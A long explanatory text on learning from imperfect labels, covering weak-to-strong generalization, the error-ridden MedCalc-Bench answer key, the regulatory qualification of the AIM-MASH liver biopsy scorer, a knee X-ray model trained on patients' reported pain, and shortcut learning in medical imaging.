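Finding a shared error takes *trusted labels*, which are more reliable answers from another source, such as examining tissue under a microscope for a disease that X-rays miss. Li and Cai's analysis shows that a small set can be enough. If a developer uses n trusted labels to decide how to mix the labels of m supervisors, the expected error exceeds that of the best mixture by at most v²(m − 1)/n, where v² is an upper limit on the mean square of the trusted labels. With five supervisors, 400 trusted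 labels and a v² of 1, that is 0.01. The formula assumes ample unlabeled data and doesn't depend on the size of the student. In simulations with 2 to 256 supervisors, it took about 100 to 750 trusted labels to judge whether training would help, with a 10% risk of any mistake.

These figures come from artificial data. The trusted labels also have to cover the cases that matter. If 1% of patients have an unusual form of a disease, a random sample of 100 patients with trusted labels has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. The trusted labels then couldn't reveal any errors the model makes on those patients.

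### Borrowing correct answers from a similar task

Developers who have no correct labels for one task may have plenty for a similar one. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, used such labels to learn when a weak supervisor is right. They gave the supervisor multiple-choice questions with known answers and recorded the activity inside its network as it finished each answer. They trained a second, small network to predict from this activity whether the answer was correct. They used the small network to filter the supervisor's answers to other sets of questions, and trained students only on the answers it rated most reliable. One supervisor got 53% of test questions right, but 98% of its answers that passed the filter were correct.

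The table gives the accuracy of three of their students, in percent. "Unfiltered" means the same number of the supervisor's labels, chosen without the filter.

| Student and task | Supervisor | Student before training | Trained on unfiltered labels | Trained on filtered labels | Trained on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, general knowledge | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
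| Qwen3-14B, general knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |

By the researchers' significance test, filtered labels did as well as correct ones for five of the eight general-knowledge students, better for one and worse for two. The filter made a large difference for OLMo2-13B. It added little in mathematics, because unfiltered labels from a supervisor that solved 4% of the problems had already produced most of the improvement.

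The scores before training also show a weakness of PGR, which is that it counts knowledge the student already had. Qwen3-14B scored 79.4% before it saw any of the supervisor's labels, which is a PGR of (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) = 0.78, so it had most of its lead over the supervisor before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student's score, which is a fairer test of what the labels contributed.

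This method reduces the need for trusted labels on the new task, but it still depends on a trusted answer key for the original questions. The filter worked when the questions changed but the format stayed the same. It was less reliable when the format also changed, for example from multiple choice to chess. Because the filter learns what "correct" means from the original answer key, it would presumably let through mistakes that the key shares with the supervisor.

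### Do fine-tuned language models filter errors in the same way?

In the linear theory, a student has a fixed list of features and can't copy errors that depend on anything else. Fine-tuning changes the features, and even flawed labels can make correct answers easier to extract from them. Burns and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on a language model's internal features, using correct labels, and it averaged 72% accuracy on a group of language tasks. When they first fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels, the same kind of classifier, again trained on correct labels, averaged 78%.

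A large network that trains all its weights could in principle copy almost any error, so if it drops some, the cause must be something other than missing features, possibly limited data. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a student with the same features and training method as its supervisor. Depending on the data, the student can still outperform the supervisor if the number of supervisor-labeled examples is in an intermediate range. With too few examples it learns too little of the truth, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's noise. They note that Busbridge and colleagues (2025) saw a similar pattern in language models, where adding more labels from the weaker model eventually eliminated the student's advantage. If the student has more features than the supervisor, extra labels can help or harm, depending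 on whether labels or features are scarcer.

Limited training time can have the same effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies small image networks with a linear supervisor and a nonlinear student. Some images contain an easy clue, such as a dog's face, some contain a hard one, such as its tail, and some contain both. The supervisor learns only the easy clue and guesses at random when an image has only the hard one. On images with both clues, its labels are mostly right, and the student can learn the hard clue from them. With enough data, the student reaches near-zero error early in training, while it still disagrees with many of the labels. If training continues until the student fits every label, its error rises to nearly the supervisor's level.

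*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar split in linear regression, where the student copies the supervisor's error in full in the directions the student has learned and suppresses it in the others. Training on the supervisor's labels also limits the student by causing it to discard information the supervisor could not represent at all.

Experiments with language models support the idea that the kind of error matters as well as the number. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with identical accuracy but different mistakes. Students did well when the mistakes were random, but they quickly learned to copy mistakes that followed an easy rule, such as always mislabeling the longest questions. In an extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's answer to the text of each question so that the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.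 With the confidence reward, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

Not every result fits a theory based on what a student can represent. Larger students have more capacity to copy their supervisors' mistakes, yet Burns and colleagues found that they copied fewer of them. Li and Cai's theorems also cover fine-tuning only where a linear approximation describes it well. So the theory gives a good reason to study the structure of labeling errors, but nobody can yet use it to calculate how much of a rater's error a fine-tuned language model will learn. Human errors may also be easier to copy than the errors in these experiments, which came from small language models, because language models learn from human writing and have had far more practice at predicting people.

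### How GPT-4's mistakes became a medical answer key

*MedCalc-Bench*, released in 2024, tests whether a language model can read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score, such as the risk of stroke. It has about 11,000 examples and covers 55 calculators that doctors use. GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from each note, and a hand-written script for each calculator then computed the answer. The paper reports that the 1,047 test examples were reviewed by hand. Other researchers later tested their models against these answers, and some trained models on them, so GPT-4's readings from early 2024 became the standard for later systems.

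Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Enhancing the Clinical Validity of a Task Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, re-examined the original release. They had a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check every test answer five times using a search engine. They counted 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6%) as likely errors because each failed at least four of the checks. They then had the model calculate every score without seeing the original answer. At least four of five attempts agreed in 887 cases. The new answer differed from the original by more than 5% in 220 of these, and the model marked another 66 as having no valid answer. Together these make up 32.2% of the 887.

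Three physicians independently calculated scores for 50 of the most disputed cases. Their answers matched the original label in 10 cases and the new label in 37. These results suggest that the new labels are usually better where the two sets conflict, although they differed from the physicians' answers in 13 cases. Because these were the hardest disagreements, neither figure estimates the accuracy of the whole benchmark.

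Some of the errors were isolated misreadings. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have recorded a patient's hemoglobin as albumin, a different blood protein. Other errors followed a rule, such as those from a script that added one component of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, twice. A model trained on the labels could learn the script's error more easily than an isolated misreading. Some questions had no sensible answer, including one that applied a formula for human patients to a cat weighing 1.1 kilograms. Questions about high doses of methadone could have more than one sensible answer, because the conversion factor was 12 under older American guidance and is 4.7 under the current version.

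These errors distort test scores as well as training. A model that gave the new answer every time would score only about 68% against the original labels on the 887 cases. The highest published score Ye and colleagues list for the benchmark is 67.7%. Systems near that level might be close to the limit for a model that answers correctly, or they might have matched some of the wrong labels, and the score doesn't show which.

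To test whether the errors affect what a model learns, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on the same 4,593 examples. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. When graded on the new labels, the first copy scored 62.6% and the second scored 71.4%. This gap of 8.8 percentage points was much smaller than the 32% of test labels in dispute, so the model trained on the original labels probably did not copy all of their errors.

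The comparison favors the new labels, however, because one model was trained on them and both were graded against them. If Gemini made a consistent mistake, a model that learned the mistake would gain points for it. The new labels also allow the answer "cannot be calculated", which is the accepted answer for 7.4% of the test cases, and training on the original labels did not reward that answer. That difference alone could account for up to 7.4 points of the gap. Grading both models on a random sample of cases that physicians had scored themselves would show how much more accurate the retrained model is.

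## Liver biopsy scoring and the case for keeping the established scale

In 2025, drug regulators in Europe and the United States each endorsed an AI system as a measuring tool for clinical trials for the first time. Both endorsed AIM-MASH, which the Boston company PathAI built to score liver biopsies on a scale that dates from 2005. PathAI trained it to match experts' scores. Holding a model's output to an established human scale in this way is *anchoring*. PathAI also extracts a finer score from the same system, which offers some evidence of what the old scale leaves out.

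### Four scores for one biopsy

MASH (metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis) is a severe form of fatty liver disease in which fat buildup causes inflammation and scarring. It can lead to cirrhosis (severe scarring), liver cancer and death. Specialists called the disease NASH until 2023, and AIM-MASH was formerly called AIM-NASH.

Cirrhosis and cancer take too long to develop for most drug trials, so companies compare biopsies taken before and after treatment. A pathologist gives each biopsy four scores under rules from the NASH Clinical Research Network, an American research group. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviewed the evidence for AIM-MASH. Its *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) quotes two studies of how well pathologists agree, by Kleiner and colleagues (2019) and Davison and colleagues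 (2020). The last two columns give the weighted kappas from these studies.

| Score | What the pathologist looks for | Range | Kleiner | Davison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat droplets in liver cells | 0–3 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Lobular inflammation | Clusters of immune cells | 0–3 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Ballooning | Swollen, damaged liver cells | 0–2 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Fibrosis | Scar tissue and how far it extends | 0–4 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

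The scores for steatosis, inflammation and ballooning add up to an activity score from 0 to 8. Trials mostly admit patients with an activity score of at least 4 and fibrosis of stage 2 or higher. A drug usually has to do better than placebo at clearing the disease without worsening fibrosis, or at lowering fibrosis by at least one stage without worsening the disease.

Ballooning shows how experts can differ. PathAI asked three liver pathologists whether each of 160 small image frames contained ballooned cells. One found them in 44% of the frames, another in 58% and the third in 69%. The third was counting a group of cells that the other two did not consider ballooned. Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. In Davison's study, the kappa between two readings of inflammation by the same person was only 0.23.

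These errors can hide a drug's effect. Suppose that 30% of treated patients and 10% of patients on placebo truly improve, and that the pathologist misses 30% of real improvements and reports improvement in 20% of patients who have none. The trial would then record improvement in 35% of treated patients (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2) and 25% of those on placebo (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2). The difference shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, so the company would need more than five times as many patients to detect it.

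A model that reproduces experts' scores without their random errors is well suited to liver biopsy trials. These trials measure the change between two biopsies from the same patient, so random errors in both readings add up. A consistent tendency to score too high largely cancels out, unless the treatment changes the features that cause it.

### From annotated tissue to a score

PathAI built AIM-MASH in two stages. According to EMA, 76 pathologists first marked features on digital slides, such as fat, ballooned cells, scar tissue and folds in the sample. PathAI used their 116,346 annotations to train image networks that label every pixel of a new slide. The training slides included biopsies from patients with hepatitis B or a bile duct disease, so the networks would learn to distinguish MASH from similar-looking conditions.

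The pixel labels show where the fat and scar tissue are, but they are not yet scores. For the next stage, ten pathologists scored whole slides on the established scale, and PathAI trained a *graph neural network*, a model that works on linked points, to predict their scores. Iyer, Juyal and Le (2024), in *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, describe how it works. The software groups neighboring pixels into a few thousand clusters and links each cluster to its five nearest neighbors. The network receives each cluster's position, shape and predicted tissue type. This layout matters because the fibrosis stage depends on where the scars are. At stage 3, for example, they form bridges across the tissue. (Iyer and colleagues give slightly lower numbers than EMA, including eight scoring pathologists instead of ten.)

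Some pathologists score consistently higher than others. The network therefore treats the score that pathologist j gives to slide x as

score = f(x) + bⱼ

where f(x) depends only on the slide and bⱼ is that pathologist's usual deviation. Training estimates both, and the finished system reports only f(x). PathAI calls this the "unbiased estimate", but it still contains any error that all ten pathologists share. The correction is also a simple shift, so it wouldn't fully remove a habit that affects only some slides, such as counting an extra type of cell as ballooned.

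PathAI accepted only scorers who passed a 20-case test that compared their scores with those of three experts from the research network. Testing for agreement makes sense here because PathAI wanted to reproduce the scale as experts use it, although in Goldberg's data, agreement with a panel was a poor guide to a judge's accuracy.

In a trial, a pathologist then checks that the sample is usable, looks for signs of other diseases and reviews the four scores. If the pathologist's own score is within one point of the system's, the system's score stands. If the scores differ by two points, the slide goes to a second pathologist, and if the two pathologists can't agree, the first one decides.

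### The European validation

PathAI ran the validation studies, and EMA reviewed them. The main study used 1,501 biopsies from three drug trials. Two expert pathologists scored each biopsy, a third settled their disagreements, and this panel's score was the reference standard. Eight other pathologists scored the biopsies unaided, with at least three reading each one, and six more scored them using AIM-MASH. PathAI then compared how closely each group agreed with the panel.

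The study counted AIM-MASH as *non-inferior* if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in kappa stayed above −0.1, and as *superior* if it stayed above zero. The table shows each kappa for agreement with the panel, and the last column compares pathologists who used the system with those who did not.

| Score | Unaided pathologists | Pathologists with AIM-MASH | AIM-MASH alone | Difference (95% interval) |
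|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.003 (−0.026 to 0.038) |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.419 | 0.416 | 0.123 (0.069 to 0.173) |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.563 | 0.562 | 0.150 (0.104 to 0.194) |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.636 | 0.008 (−0.026 to 0.039) |

AIM-MASH was non-inferior on all four scores and superior on inflammation and ballooning, the two on which unaided pathologists agreed least with the panel. One would expect this pattern if the system's main advantage is that it removes random error.

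The result for ballooning is more convincing than the one for inflammation. In an earlier study of 607 biopsies, AIM-MASH alone had a kappa of 0.60 for ballooning, against 0.43 for unaided pathologists, which is similar to the main study. For inflammation, the earlier kappas were nearly equal, at 0.41 and 0.40. The system's kappa barely changed in the main study, but the unaided pathologists' fell to 0.30. When EMA asked about this, PathAI replied that the main study was larger and more varied, and that the system's percentage agreement with the panel had risen. EMA accepted the explanation.

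As EMA pointed out, a comparison with a panel is more useful than one with individual pathologists, because in trials one pathologist with AIM-MASH is meant to replace a whole panel. PathAI therefore combined the unaided readings into a second panel. Pathologists with AIM-MASH agreed with the reference panel slightly less than this second panel did, though still within the 0.1 margin. The data support the claim that the system is not much worse than a panel, which is more modest than the claim in PathAI's press release (2025) that it is "as accurate as a consensus of pathologists".

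In this study, "superior" means in closer agreement with the expert panel. The validation did not compare the scores with later cirrhosis, liver cancer or death.

The evidence on consistency doesn't depend on the panel. AIM-MASH always gives the same scores to the same image. When technicians rescanned slides on the same scanner on different days, its scores matched 93% to 96% of the time, depending on the feature. With different scanners and operators at three sites, they matched 85% to 91% of the time. Pairs of pathologists in the same study agreed 45% to 70% of the time. Variation in scanning therefore adds some random error, but much less than changing pathologists does.

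### What the regulators allowed

EMA's medicines committee adopted its opinion on February 27, 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced its decision on December 8. PathAI first met the FDA about the project in January 2020, so US qualification took nearly six years.

Both agencies *qualified* the system, meaning that drug companies may rely on it for a stated purpose. A single pathologist can use AIM-MASH in phase 2 and 3 trials to select patients and judge whether their biopsies improved, but doctors may not use it to diagnose patients. In the United States, a company can cite the qualification in a drug application without the FDA reviewing the tool again. According to the FDA (2025), pathologists remain fully responsible for the final interpretation. The agency describes agreement with the experts as "similar" with and without the system, and does not use the word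 "superior".

The European qualification covers only a locked model, one that PathAI no longer trains, and slides from one type of scanner. EMA has no procedure for amending a qualification. A drug company that uses a later version must document every change in its drug application, and a major change might require PathAI to qualify the system again. The permitted use also excludes identifying cirrhosis as a trial's final outcome.

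This arrangement discourages improvement, since a better model would require new paperwork and perhaps a new review. But it also ensures that every biopsy in a trial is read the same way, which no pathologist can guarantee.

### The argument for anchoring

A company that keeps the old scale can defend that choice with four claims. The first is that new results will be comparable with those of past trials. The second is that doctors already know how the scores relate to patients' health. The third is that a pathologist can reject a wrong score. The fourth is that the company has to prove only that its system agrees with experts, not that a new measurement is better. The evidence on AIM-MASH supports some of these claims more strongly than others.

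#### Comparability with past trials

PathAI rescored several completed trials without a reviewing pathologist. One was a phase 2 trial of resmetirom, which later became the first approved drug for MASH. EMA gives the share of patients who improved according to AIM-MASH and two human readers:

| Scored by | Activity score fell by 2 or more: drug / placebo | MASH cleared without worse fibrosis: drug / placebo |
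|---|---|---|
| AIM-MASH | 41% / 19% | 26% / 7% |
| Trial's central pathologist | 56% / 26% | 25% / 6% |
| Second pathologist | 42% / 19% | 21% / 3% |

All three sets of scores showed a statistically significant benefit on both measures. On the activity score, AIM-MASH's figure for treated patients was 15 percentage points below the central pathologist's but almost exactly matched the second pathologist's. A company that planned a new trial around the older 56% might therefore get a lower figure with AIM-MASH, but a change of pathologist might lower it just as much.

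In ATLAS, a trial of the drugs cilofexor and firsocostat, the difference went the other way. Iyer and colleagues report that, according to AIM-MASH, the activity score fell by at least two points in 60% of patients on the combination and 24% on placebo. According to the central pathologist, it fell that much in 35% and 11%. They emphasize that the gap between the combination and placebo was larger with AIM-MASH, at 35 percentage points instead of 25. But AIM-MASH recorded more improvement in both groups, and the combination's relative effect was about the same. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of improvement on the combination and on placebo, was 5.1 with AIM-MASH and 5.7 with the pathologist.

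Rescoring biopsies with AIM-MASH can change a trial's conclusion. A trial of pegbelfermin showed a statistically significant benefit with AIM-MASH but not with the original pathologist's scores. In a trial of semaglutide, AIM-MASH showed a clearer rise in benefit with dose but smaller effects at the lower doses. The EMA found the changes reassuring because they went in both directions, although there were only five examples, all supplied by PathAI.

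Trials that used AIM-MASH would also admit somewhat different patients. Pathologists who used it recognized 9 percentage points more of the patients whom the panel placed in fibrosis stages 2 and 3 than unaided pathologists did, but correctly excluded 9 points fewer of the other patients. So anchoring makes it reasonable to compare a drug's advantage over placebo across trials. Comparisons of the percentages of patients who improve are less reliable, as they already were when people did all the scoring.

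#### What the scores say about patients' futures

EMA's opinion did not test this claim. It cites a 2015 paper by Angulo and colleagues whose title reports that fibrosis, but no other feature of the biopsy, is associated with long-term outcomes. AIM-MASH improved on individual pathologists in scoring inflammation and ballooning but made almost no difference in scoring fibrosis. If the 2015 paper is right, the two scores it improved matter less to patients. But the 2019 paper by Kleiner and colleagues reports an association between disease activity and progression, so the question isn't settled.

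A patient's activity score can also improve while the disease gets worse, because fat in the liver tends to decrease as scarring advances. Iyer and colleagues saw the same pattern in ATLAS, where livers with more scar tissue had slightly lower steatosis scores. A model that copied the scale perfectly would reproduce this problem, though trial rules that forbid worsening fibrosis offer some protection against it.

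A well-established link between human fibrosis scores and later illness may not hold for a model's scores. AIM-MASH and the panel often disagree by a stage, and the link would weaken if AIM-MASH tended to be wrong about the patients at highest risk. Finding out requires following patients and comparing how well the two sets of scores predicted what happened to them.

#### The pathologist's power to reject a score

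Having a pathologist review AIM-MASH's scores added little to their accuracy. For steatosis, inflammation and ballooning, review changed agreement with the panel by no more than 0.003.

Under the review rules, AIM-MASH's score stands when the pathologists disagree with it by one point, which happened in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature. Many trials look for an improvement of one stage of fibrosis, so an error large enough to turn a failure into a success can pass review. Differences of two points, which trigger a second opinion, occurred in only 0.3% to 1.8% of cases. They were most common for fibrosis, where review raised the kappa from 0.636 to 0.653, so pathologists may have caught some serious errors there.

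PathAI has a good reason for the one-point rule. If pathologists could replace any score they disagreed with, their random errors would return and the system would lose its main advantage. A stricter review would catch more of the model's mistakes but add more human ones. The EMA advised drug companies to check whether a drug's effect looks different when they use only AIM-MASH's scores for the slides that pathologists rejected.

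Pathologists who review the same AIM-MASH scores also agree with each other almost perfectly. On 79 shared slides, their kappas ranged from 0.91 to 1, while those of unaided pathologists were all below 0.74 and sometimes near zero. This agreement is useful for running a trial, but it doesn't independently confirm the scores, because the pathologists were mostly accepting the same number.

The pathologist's review is more valuable for catching problems that AIM-MASH's four scores don't report, such as a badly stained slide or signs of another liver disease.

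#### A narrow claim to prove

PathAI had to show that its scores matched an expert panel's about as closely as a pathologist's do. It could do this with stored biopsies, without waiting years for patients to fall ill. A company with a new kind of measurement would also have to show what its numbers mean. For example, Histoindex's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* proposes a fully quantitative, stain-free measure of fibrosis to the FDA. Agreement with pathologists would not be enough to justify such a measure, because it is meant to record something they don't.

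Even so, the evidence for AIM-MASH has gaps. Less than 1% of the biopsies in the main study had no fibrosis, and only 2% had the highest inflammation score. Pathologists using AIM-MASH had a kappa 0.04 lower than unaided pathologists when separating fibrosis stages 0 and 1 from the higher stages, and the confidence interval for the difference extended to −0.13, past the non-inferiority margin. That margin is generous for inflammation, where unaided pathologists had a kappa of only 0.30. All the validation data came from the United States, and PathAI recruited the readers, including the panel, from its own network of pathologists.

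A test of agreement also counts any improvement on the panel's scores as an error. The test is acceptable when the goal is to replace three pathologists with one pathologist and a computer, but it would be a poor way to look for a better measure of liver disease.

On balance, the case for anchoring is strong for the use that regulators allowed. Trials already depend on these scores, random error in them is expensive, and AIM-MASH reduces that error. The evidence gives much weaker support to the idea that the old scale measures the right things, because almost none of it addresses that.

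### A finer score from the same system

AIM-MASH reports whole-number scores, but its network first calculates a continuous value and then converts it to a score. PathAI rescales these values so that each score covers one unit. For example, fibrosis stage 3 runs from 3.0 to 4.0, and stage 4 from 4.0 to 5.0. A biopsy at 3.9 is still in stage 3, but the network places it close to stage 4.

A model trained on whole-number scores can learn positions between them because experts disagree, even though that disagreement makes any single score unreliable. Suppose pathologists put 20% of one group of similar slides and 80% of another in stage 3, and the rest of both groups in stage 2. A model that predicts the average score will place the first group near 2.2 and the second near 2.8, although nobody gave any slide a decimal score. Consistent with this, Iyer and colleagues found that the continuous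 scores rose with the average of three pathologists' scores on slides from a trial that PathAI had not used for training.

They then tested whether a patient's position within a stage predicts later outcomes, using data from STELLAR-3 and STELLAR-4, two large trials of an unsuccessful drug. The first followed 725 patients with stage 3 fibrosis to see who developed cirrhosis. The second followed 794 patients who already had cirrhosis to see who developed complications of the disease (liver-related events). The table shows how well each score ranked the patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

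| Patients | Whole-number fibrosis score | Continuous fibrosis score |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 3, progressing to cirrhosis | 0.59 (0.55 to 0.63) | 0.66 (0.60 to 0.71) |
| Stage 4, having a liver-related event | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.59) | 0.61 (0.51 to 0.71) |

The continuous score predicted better in both groups. Some improvement was likely, because the whole-number score could barely rank patients whom pathologists had already placed in the same stage. Still, the result suggests that "stage 3" includes patients with different risks and that the difference is partly visible in the biopsy.

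The evidence is stronger for stage 3 than for stage 4, but the stage 3 outcome is less independent of the scale because cirrhosis is the next stage on it. If pathologists diagnosed cirrhosis from a later biopsy, a patient at 3.9 could receive that diagnosis after a small change or a slightly different reading, while a patient at 3.1 would need a large one. Liver-related events avoid this problem, but the lower end of the interval for them was 0.51, barely better than guessing.

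Iyer and colleagues also divided each group at a cutoff, 3.6 for stage 3 and 4.6 for stage 4, and found that patients above it got worse sooner (P < 0.0001 and P = 0.03). But they chose the cutoffs that separated the patients best and tested them on the same patients, which makes the P-values too small. Correcting for this could easily make the stage 4 result non-significant. AIM-MASH had also been trained partly on slides from both trials. The training did not use the patients' outcomes, so the model could not have memorized them, but it may score these slides more accurately than new ones.

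### The ATLAS reanalysis

No treatment met the main goal of the ATLAS trial. Iyer and colleagues reanalyzed data from patients who took both cilofexor and firsocostat and from those on placebo. They reported that the combination reduced the continuous fibrosis score significantly more than placebo did (P = 0.02). The simpler measure they used for comparison, the percentage of tissue that is scar, showed no significant difference (P = 0.21).

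This comparison included only the 23 patients whose fibrosis had improved by at least one stage without worsening disease, according to AIM-MASH itself. Seventeen had taken the drugs and six had taken placebo, so there were 102 (17 × 6) pairs of one treated patient and one on placebo. The test statistics imply that the treated patient had the larger fall in the continuous score in about 82 pairs (80%), and the larger fall in the percentage of scar tissue in about 63 (62%).

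The result shows that, among patients who improved, those on the drugs improved more, but not that the drugs work. Random assignment makes the whole treatment group comparable with the whole placebo group, but patients who improve on a drug may differ from those who improve without one. Comparing all 99 patients in the reanalysis would be a much better test. Iyer and colleagues also note that the continuous score fell in patients who improved and rose in those who did not. This mostly follows from the method, because the same network was used to classify patients as improved or not.

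### Does the finer score escape the old scale's limits?

It avoids one of them, the small number of categories. A patient can move from 3.8 to 3.2 without changing stage, and a trial that counts only whole stages would miss that change. The scores also correlate with some measurements that don't depend on a pathologist. In ATLAS, the rank correlation was 0.33 between the continuous fibrosis score and liver stiffness, which doctors measure from outside the body, and 0.52 between the steatosis score and liver fat on an MRI scan.

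The spacing of the new scores is still a convention, as it was for the old ones. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that a change from 3.0 to 3.2 may not mean the same as a change from 4.0 to 4.2, and that nobody yet knows how large a change has to be before a patient benefits. PathAI offers the continuous scores for research use only, in a separate product called AIM-MASH+ (*AI-based MASH Scoring*). The qualified version gives the old whole-number scores.

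The finer score also keeps the established scale's criteria. Training rewarded the network for using a feature that predicts liver failure only if pathologists' scores happened to vary with that feature. Yet those scores seem to miss some predictive features. In earlier work that Iyer and colleagues cite, PathAI's image models measured inflammation around the liver's portal tracts, where its blood vessels and bile ducts run. The established scale does not score this inflammation, but a larger inflamed area predicted faster progression. A larger bile duct area and more ballooning relative to fat were both associated with more liver-related events. The image networks in AIM-MASH already mark portal inflammation on each slide, but the system does not score it separately.

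Nearly all of these results come from the developer, PathAI, which funded the study by Iyer and colleagues, employed most of its authors and keeps the model's code private. Several other authors worked for Gilead, the company behind ATLAS. EMA questioned PathAI closely and obtained further analyses, but collected no data of its own. An outside group could test the cutoff of 3.6 on a trial that was not used to build AIM-MASH. It could also compare the continuous score with a model trained on which patients later became ill. If that model predicted illness much better, the old scores would be the wrong training target, even on a continuous scale.

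## Training on pain reports and later disease instead of expert grades

PathAI's continuous liver score is finer than the pathologists' scores, but PathAI still trained it on those scores. In a study published in 2021, a team of computer scientists, economists and public health researchers trained a network on knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients reported, instead of the Kellgren-Lawrence grade that a radiologist gave each X-ray.

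The team wanted to know why Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. Black patients' knees might be in worse condition in a way the grade misses. Or the cause might lie outside the knee, since stress and isolation can make the same damage hurt more. The answer affects treatment, because surgery and physical therapy only help with causes inside the knee. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the grading scale decades ago in white British populations, so it could plausibly miss something in other patients.

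### A network trained on pain

The X-rays came from 4,172 people in the Osteoarthritis Initiative who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. At up to five visits, they answered questions about pain in each knee during activities such as straightening it. The answers give a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients had severe pain (86.1 or below) 58% of the time, compared with 38% for patients overall.

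Each knee at each visit counted as one observation. The team trained the network on 25,049 observations and tested it on 11,320 more, from 1,295 patients whom they had set aside before any analysis. The network received only the X-ray, but the team did not throw away the radiologists' work. Training minimized

(pain − predicted pain)² + λ × the sum of (feature − predicted feature)²

where the features were 19 things that radiologists had scored, including bone spurs and the Kellgren-Lawrence grade itself, and λ sets how much they count. Pain was the goal, and the expert scores steered the network toward parts of the image that doctors already considered meaningful.

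On the test patients, the network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain (95% confidence interval 13% to 19%) and the grade explained 10% (8% to 13%). The comparison was fair because the team first converted each of the five grades into the pain level that fitted it best in the training data. Even the network's score left 84% of the variation unexplained, so neither measure is much use for telling how much a particular patient's knee hurts.

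### How a score "accounts for" a gap in pain

Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. To see how much of this gap went with visible damage, the team fitted a regression:

pain = constant + g × (1 if the patient is Black, 0 if not) + s × severity score

Here g is the gap between Black and other patients with the same severity score. The team fitted the equation once with the grade as the severity score and once with the network's prediction, and did the same for income and education.

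| Severity score in the regression | Gap by race | Gap by income | Gap by education |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Kellgren-Lawrence grade | 9.7 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Network trained on pain | 6.1 | 2.9 | 3.7 |

The grade reduced the 10.6-point racial gap by 0.9 points, so it "accounts for" about 9% of the gap (confidence interval 3% to 16%). The network's score reduced the gap by 4.5 points, or about 43% (33% to 56%).

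Because of how regression works, the reduction always equals s times the difference between the two groups' average severity scores. So the 43% reduction means that the network rated Black patients' knees as considerably worse on average, and that its ratings correlated with pain among patients of the same race. The team concluded that much of the extra pain comes from inside the knee, which follows only if the ratings reflect the condition of the knee and nothing else that an X-ray might reveal.

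### More than a finer version of the grade

A continuous score can predict better than a five-point grade simply because it has more steps. To rule this out, the team sorted the network's predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the five grades. This coarse version still explained 15% of the variation in pain, and it reduced the racial gap by 4.5 times as much as the grade did, compared with 4.7 times for the continuous version. It matched the radiologist's grade for only 49% of knees. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from ranking the knees differently than the radiologist did, which the finer liver score was never trained to do.

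The network also used information beyond the features that radiologists already score. Together, the radiologists' 19 scores explained 73% of the variation in its predictions, but the predictions were just as strongly related to pain after the team controlled for all 19. When a regression included both the grade and the network's score, the grade did not significantly improve the prediction of pain.

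The score also predicted later pain. Among patients with the same pain at the start, those with a score one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits.

But the team could not identify the features the network used. They published a map of one X-ray in which the space between the bones influenced the prediction most, but the map doesn't show what the network detected there. A surgeon can check a radiologist's claim that a knee has a bone spur, but has no similar way to check the network's score.

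### Beer and refried beans

In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling, at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, trained networks of the same type on the same collection of X-rays to predict two absurd targets, whether a patient avoided beer and whether a patient avoided refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from 4,789 patients (Witherspoon 2025, *Beer, beans, and medicine*). The networks scored 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans on the ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5.

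Knee X-rays don't show what a person eats, so the networks had found *shortcuts*, which are patterns that predict the label in the available data but have nothing to do with what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose patients at one clinic drink less beer than average, and the clinic's X-ray machine produces slightly brighter images. A network can then use brightness to predict that a patient doesn't drink beer. Testing the network on new patients from the same clinics won't expose the problem, because the same pattern holds for them.

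The Osteoarthritis Initiative collected its X-rays at five clinical sites. In an earlier study, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (2024), Koback, Hill and colleagues trained a network that identified an X-ray's site with over 95% accuracy. They also found that patients' characteristics and outcomes varied significantly between sites, so recognizing the site could help a network predict an outcome. In the beer and beans study, networks could also identify the maker of the X-ray machine and even the year of the image. According to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, removing such clues helped only a little because the networks learned other hidden patterns instead.

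*SHORTKIT-ML* lists several shortcuts found elsewhere in medical imaging. Some networks detected a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors had already inserted to treat it. In another case, the identity of the scanner perfectly predicted hip fracture labels.

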